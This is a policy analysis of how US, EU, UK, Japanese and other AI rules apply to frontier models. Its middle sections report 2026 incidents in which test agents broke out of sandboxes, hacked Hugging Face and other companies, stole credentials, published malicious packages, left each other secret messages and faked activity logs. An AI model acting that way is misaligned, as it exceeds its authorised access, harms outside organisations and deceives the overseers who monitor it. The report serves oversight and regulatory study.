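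A developer can ask the government whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. If a company planned to release a model to its first partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, officials could start testing on 1 September, six weeks before the public launch.

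The order sets no penalty for companies that do not take part. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed such a system without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Agencies finished the framework on time. It covers tests of models' offensive hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Little else about it is public. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House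 then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help companies train models to do well on it and might also help attackers. But De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long stated publicly which key lengths they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A similar rule for AI would let a developer predict whether its next model was covered, and would not reveal any test questions. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

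### What happens if a company declines

On paper, nothing happens. The events of June made companies doubt it.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. According to CSIS, a directive barred people who were not US citizens from using the models. In practice, the entire public lost access, presumably because an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship. The shutdown lasted 19 days, and De Mooy notes that customers learned without warning that the government could cut them off from one of their main suppliers.

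Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access under these arrangements by August, and that the government had not published its criteria for choosing them.

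The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only and warns that a president could use it to reward friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a de facto system of preapproval.

"Licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI behaved, since it waited for permission that no law required. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence because the public record does not show that the company had refused a test, and the Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But even without knowing why the government acted, the next developer to receive a request knows that Commerce can use export controls and that refusing might cost it weeks of sales.

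A company in that position has fewer protections than it would have in the EU. Before the European Commission withdraws a model, it must state its grounds and normally has to hear the developer. The American framework has no published list of possible decisions, no deadline after which a model may go ahead, and no known appeal process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that by mid-October outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress observes that Biden's order, which Trump had campaigned against, imposed small duties by comparison.

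### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company also promised to have an independent outside auditor assess whether those controls work, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

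The audit promise goes further than SB 53 and resembles the duty in Illinois, except that Illinois requires the audit by law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said that about ten people would watch over it. ABC News reported that in November the administration had still not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. The accord's text suggests that Congress might one day turn the steps into law.

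### The order against state laws

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements to both state and federal laws. In July 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. Trump took up state AI laws again that December in an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

Only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can override a state law, so the December executive order works by indirect pressure. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, for example by arguing that a law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. It also threatened states with "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal money, including part of a $42 billion broadband program.

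In response, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the administration from spending federal funds on carrying out the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Republican and Democratic state lawmakers said they would keep passing AI laws, and they have. The order and SB 53 both remain in place in December 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

### Bills in Congress

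In March 2026, the administration published recommendations for a federal AI law that would set a light national framework and preempt state laws the administration considers burdensome. Congress has not passed such a law. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the proposal that would affect California most. It would combine transparency duties, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to De Mooy, and it uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations. For three years after enactment, it would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that nobody had formally introduced it as of early December.

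How much state law is preempted could depend heavily on the word "specifically". SB 53's rules on safety frameworks would probably be preempted, as would much of AB 1. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business, so Attorney General Bonta could argue that his suit against OpenAI would survive. A developer would reply that a court order telling it how to test its models regulates model development, whatever law the judge relies on. Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from 50 sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress would cancel working state laws in return for federal duties that an agency might not enforce. SB 53 already offers a more modest solution for incident reports by letting California accept a federal regime that is at least as strict.

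Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so as of December the draft is a company proposal under revision.

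That draft's requirement to go to court would have given Anthropic a hearing in June, before Commerce cut off its customers. It would also have slowed the government down if Mythos had been as dangerous as officials feared, and the judge would have had to assess partly classified evidence.

Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have also proposed a bill, which Congress has not passed. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are other early attempts at federal rules, according to the Center for American Progress. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Two more proposals concern voluntary testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on the testing center, and a June draft from the House Science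 Committee (2026) provides for federal work on AI evaluation and voluntary standards. A statute would at least make it harder for an administration to close the center or change its purpose, though neither title suggests that companies would have to let the center test their models.

### The Federal Trade Commission

One US federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can punish a developer for breaking a voluntary promise. It enforces a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that outside experts test every model and then skips the tests, the claim may be deceptive. The FTC has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them, but not that the model was dangerous.

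The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. By early December the investigation had not led to a public complaint against either company.

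If the FTC brings a deception case, the likely result is a settlement. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that often lasts 20 years, and each later violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. Such an order could in effect make a company's safety tests compulsory. As under SB 53, a developer can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises vague, and a developer that has never said anything about safety is hard to accuse of deception. The FTC could allege unfairness without pointing to a promise, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

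### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's testing body is much larger than America's, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year if the Associated Press comparison is right. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company.

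AISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, several leading developers said they would let governments test their models before release, and the Seoul commitments followed six months later. AISI has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In return for access, companies get free testing from specialists who can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. If AISI finds a flaw, the company can fix it before a customer or criminal discovers it. The company can also mention the test in its system card.

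AISI publishes some of its findings. In April 2026 it reported on an early version of Mythos. Testers asked the model to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles, it succeeded 73% of the time.

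Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). This uncertainty matters less for a safety decision, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A more serious limitation is that the practice network had no staff defending it and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in, but not that it could defeat a bank's security team.

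British ministers have promised to make some of this a legal requirement. Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to legislate. Ministers then postponed the bill, partly to avoid driving away investment and to stay close to Washington. As of December 2026, Parliament has not passed one.

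The delay leaves AISI dependent on American companies and perhaps on American officials. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to a model even when both AISI and the developer want the test.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act and the Hiroshima reports

Japan has an AI statute, but its purpose is to encourage the technology. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. It sets no compute threshold and has no separate category for frontier models.

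Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. The Act has no fines or other penalties. If a developer refused a government request for the results of its biological tests, officials could say that it had failed to cooperate, but could not punish it under the Act.

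Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal guidance, and domestic firms that need their goodwill usually comply. Such guidance has less influence on foreign developers with few staff in Tokyo, but ministers can still turn to other laws. When users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, made sexualized images of real people in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X, xAI's sister company, to improve its safeguards, and the responsible minister said that legal measures were possible if it did not.

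For disclosure, Japan relies on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme it launched while chairing the G7 in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting on their limits and protecting their weights. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting system for companies that say they follow the code.

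A participating company answers a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how it identifies risks, secures its models and responds to incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, and companies are expected to update them every year. About 20 organizations filed in the first round in April 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu.

Because companies answer the same questions, their reports are easier to compare than their safety frameworks. But each report covers the whole company, so it may not show how any particular model performed. Nobody checks the answers against internal records, and the scheme has no penalty for a false one. The FTC or a state attorney general might be able to treat a false answer as deceptive, which would give the Japanese scheme more force in California than in Japan.

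### Whether voluntary access is better than a legal duty

Developers may show more to voluntary testers than to regulators. A developer that has to comply with a law will ask its lawyers what the minimum is, and anything it hands over could become evidence against it. Under a voluntary agreement, its engineers can explain odd results, give testers an unfinished model and supply a version without safeguards. The record so far supports this. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the EU AI Office had not announced any by early December. This comparison somewhat favors CAISI, because the EU's powers were only four months old. Voluntary testers can also change their methods in a week, whereas the Commission needed a long procedural regulation before it could start.

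This arrangement is weak because a company can stop cooperating when a test would matter most. A developer has the strongest reason to refuse when its own results look bad and a competitor is about to launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, according to Time, gave it to AISI only afterwards. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disputed that, and the government could not compel it to act differently.

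Governments can also withdraw. The US center lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its findings in the same year that its London counterpart first recorded a model completely taking over its test network. A statute could have required the US center to report to Congress and given it a budget that did not depend on White House interest.

A legal duty could coexist with voluntary testing. The law could set a minimum, such as a fixed number of days' access for a government tester before release, and companies could continue to offer more. Some companies would probably become more guarded, since the testers would belong to a body that could use the results against the companies. Separating the testers from the enforcement staff would reduce that problem, but only if the testers could withhold some findings from them. A legislature that has just made testing compulsory may not accept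 that arrangement.

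## The summer 2026 incidents under each regime

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. The incidents caused no known injuries, but officials had to decide whether the incidents fell under their new laws. California said that SB 53 did not require a report of the best-known case. The European Commission has questioned both companies but has not announced a conclusion.

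### What the companies reported

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. During the testing, agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model the company never planned to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

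The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. The company reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to say that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack.

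*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that Anthropic found when it reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

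In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company also changed its view of the first three cases. It had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but further tests suggested the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt by any of the models to hide what they had done.

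| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 10–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads investigators to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
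| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and tries to reach the three organizations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish an independent one |
| September | Anthropic discloses the fourth case |

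Hugging Face had detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

### SB 53's four categories

SB 53 applies only if the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI describes its research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders cannot confirm that it passed the threshold. If all the models did, the four categories of reportable incident apply as follows:

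| Category | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Also far below the threshold |
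| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable | Probably not |

The fourth category, which does not require harm, fits best. According to Mission Local, METR reported that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on looks like using deception to subvert its monitoring.

SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill. Agents had also begun exchanging unauthorized messages in May, during training rather than an evaluation.

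The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point out that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, and that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On the other hand, the agents were trying to get test answers, and their behavior depended heavily on the test conditions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI owed California a report, but a court could also reasonably reject that argument.

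At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

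If the fourth category applied, OpenAI's report was due by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the intrusion. The state's lawyers could argue for a June deadline, because an OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' behavior in late May. The company's public announcement would not have counted as a report to the Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

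Anthropic's cases fit the fourth category less well because the company found no concealment. The Mythos 5 case comes closest. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the transcript, the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring because the model had repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. But that monitor was not running during the original test, so the model did not subvert it.

### Wiener's change of view

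Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he regretted the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, and told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of their controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The duty would have applied even if no one was injured and the model deceived no one. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it could not have justified staying silent on the ground that the damage was small.

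Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is much less certain. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, argues that its mandatory audits and safety duties would have given the state a head start on preventing losses of control. But an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a message board that agents created in May. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

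### Internal use and the companies' own frameworks

Two of SB 53's other duties applied whether or not the incidents were reportable. One is to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators created this duty for models like OpenAI's research model, which never left the company.

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group once it had finished investigating. If that review assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally, OpenAI should have sent the state a summary. The same would apply to Anthropic if it made such an assessment of its own research model. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether either company sent one. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether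 anyone was complying with SB 53.

The other duty is to follow the company's own safety framework. The attorney general could question OpenAI's compliance on several points in the company's account of the summer. The team that saw the warning signs in May did not make their significance clear to the people who handled an outage the agents caused on 5 July. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

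These were serious failures, but they violate SB 53 only if OpenAI had promised to do better. Its framework under the act does not say which internal tests OpenAI will monitor or how quickly staff must pass on a warning. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is stricter about the most dangerous models, requiring safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches "Critical" capability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level for cybersecurity. If they were right, the state could allege a broken commitment, but it would first have to establish that the Preparedness Framework counts as part of OpenAI's framework under the act.

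Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner should have checked the machines' internet access and could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. These lapses would violate SB 53 only if Anthropic's framework had promised those checks.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. Informing the Commission privately is not necessarily the same as filing a formal incident report, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have filed one.

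OpenAI's record on smaller incidents is less clear. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

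The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another May event, in which its agents turned a dormant German-language wiki into a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had received a report, but Euractiv wrote 11 days after that confirmation that OpenAI had not reported the event. The Commission would not give the filing date, which matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before they discussed it publicly.

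### The AI Office's questions

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Euronews's reporting, as summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

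In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked further, more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may have trouble fining either company for what happened before 2 August, when its power to impose fines took effect. This is an inference from the general rule against retroactive penalties, and no EU court has considered the question under the AI Act. A company that still owed a report after that date would have a weaker argument against a fine.

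### Whether the EU Act covers a model under test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Bastians (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about this attack but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

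The best argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for smaller technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe and that its developer must report serious incidents. OpenAI was testing Sol with reduced safeguards, but the Commission's guidelines treat different versions as one model, so the exemption for testing before release is hard to apply.

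This argument depends on when GPT-5.6 happened to launch. The model came out in early July, according to DW, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two days after the US government cleared its broad launch. If the launch had been delayed by another week, OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet placed any of the models involved on the EU market, even though the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

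The status of the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack, is harder to determine. OpenAI never planned to release it, so the exemption appears to apply. But if it came from the same pretraining run as a released model, the Commission could argue under its guidelines that the research model was already on the market. OpenAI's public descriptions do not settle this.

The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. A regulator could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once a model attacks a real company. The Act's definition of real-world testing favors the developers, because it describes a temporary test deliberately run outside a laboratory to collect data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended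 to keep their tests closed.

Anthropic's four cases all occurred in tests that the company regularly runs before release. Küsters's reading would exempt all of them, including the one in which real companies installed a malicious package, unless one of the models shared a pretraining run with an earlier Claude already on the market.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers of upper-tier models to manage risks from "development" as well as from release and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But Article 2(8) exempts pre-release testing from the whole regulation, and a court could reconcile the two by limiting the duty to further development of models already on the market. The Commission's case is strong for GPT-5.6 Sol but uncertain for a model that has never been released. According to MLex, the incidents have led lawmakers and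 legal experts to ask whether the Act needs amending.

### Whether the harm was serious enough

Even if the Act covers the models, developers have to report only serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not shut down a power grid. It might have breached EU laws that protect fundamental rights if the private data included Europeans' personal information, but OpenAI has not said that the data did.

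The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, applies more clearly. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and full control of another company's server should qualify. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were linked to the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

The German wiki is a weaker case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit agents' messages on an abandoned website into any part of the Act's definition. He suggests that OpenAI may have filed anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because a narrow reading would have looked bad after the company promised to disclose more.

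The Code also has rules for "near misses", which the Act does not mention. A company must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, and it may also have to update its Model Report because of near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn from a later document about an event too minor for an incident report. SB 53 has no general duty to track near misses, though a developer can promise to do so in its framework.

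### New York, Illinois, South Korea and China

No official in New York, Illinois, South Korea or China is publicly known to have ruled on these incidents, so any account of how their laws would apply is an inference.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It now resembles SB 53, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have raised the same dispute over deception. If the Act had required a report, OpenAI would have had only 72 hours to file it, until 23 July. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have applied to the attack more clearly, because it covered autonomous behavior that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

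Illinois's SB 315 probably wasn't in force either, since Illinois laws ordinarily take effect no earlier than the January after they pass. Its audits might have revealed more than its incident rules. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, they studied activity from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. An auditor checking whether a company follows its safety framework would need to examine both.

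South Korea's AI Basic Act was in force, but the ministry had suspended most enforcement. Under the ministry's guidelines, OpenAI's first report on a loss of control would have been due by 21 July. The duty may not have applied, though, because the models would have had to meet all three of the law's conditions, and the Act covers foreign AI only if it affects South Korea's market or users. GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify if it was available there. It is harder to argue that the research model does, unless the attack affected Korean users of Hugging Face.

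As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But China's rules for generative AI services would not have covered these tests, because neither company offers its models to the public in mainland China.

A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position might still have had to report under China's cybersecurity rules, because the agents also took over part of their own developer's network. If the damage was serious enough, most network operators would have had four hours to report it. The duty would depend on the damage to the network, not on whether a model had escaped its developer's control.

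## Which models each regime covers

For many models, including the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, outsiders cannot confirm that training passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the main duties in California, New York and South Korea.

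### The definitions side by side

| Regime | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Power to designate smaller models | Trigger based on use | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million for the stricter tier | None | None | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million for the stricter tier | None | None | Legislature |
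| EU, upper tier | More than 10^25 | None | Commission | Number of users can support a designation | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| South Korea, Article 32 | At least 10^26, plus two other conditions | None | None | Separate duties for high-impact AI | Government, by decree |
| China, generative AI rules | None | None | None | Public services, with stricter duties for those that could influence opinion | Not applicable |
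| US, Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | None | None | NSA director, based on hacking ability | None | Not applicable |

Illinois's SB 315, inspired by California's SB 53, applies its audit duty to large developers. The United Kingdom and Japan have no legal threshold for frontier models.

The EU has the broadest compute-based definition, because a model can enter the upper tier either by passing 10^25 operations or by designation. South Korea has the narrowest, because a model must pass a threshold ten times higher and also meet the two other conditions. California's SB 53 was broader until late amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

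### Five models under these rules

Leading developers rarely publish the training compute of their current models, so the most reliable figures are for older ones.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea) | Above 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, closed) | Above 10^26 (outside guess) | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, 2026, closed) | Below 10^26 (outside guess) | Probably not | Probably |
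| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024, open weights) | 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta's figure) | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024, open weights) | 3.3 × 10^24 (estimate from DeepSeek's figures) | No | No |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024, open weights) | 8 × 10^23 (estimate from Microsoft's figures) | No | No |

The guesses for the two Claude models come from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs on the forum LessWrong.

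DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula in the background section gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and put the model in the EU's upper tier.

DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 exceed the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, so they belong in the EU's lower tier unless the Commission designates them for the upper one. Llama 3.1 405B is in the upper tier, so it gets no exemption for being open. All three models were available before August 2025, so their developers generally have until August 2027 to comply.

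In China, a company that offered the public a general chatbot built on Phi-4 would have to complete the filing or registration process, even though training Phi-4 took less than a hundredth of the computation needed to pass California's threshold.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103–306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45–148 above 10^26. These forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so the 10^26 forecast may also be too high.

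### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the laws

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) made the statement about 10^26 operations its headline finding. Kaplan added that many of the models used "considerably less" and that some below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. He did not give a figure for each model.

Whether these models fall outside SB 53 depends on what Anthropic counted. The act counts reinforcement learning and other later training along with the original run, so a model could have been below the threshold on pretraining alone but above it under the act. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

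Anthropic's count therefore appears to match the statutory one for the main stages of training, but it may differ in some details. If Anthropic built a model by continuing to train an earlier one, the act would count the computation used for both, and the company has not said publicly whether its figures do. The act also doesn't make clear whether computation used to generate synthetic data counts. These details could matter for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but probably not for one that used "considerably less".

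Assuming the counts match, California doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold. National Law Review notes that the report is due for a new or substantially modified frontier model, which these models are not. Anthropic usually publishes a system card with a major release anyway, but it could stop doing so for these models without breaking that rule.

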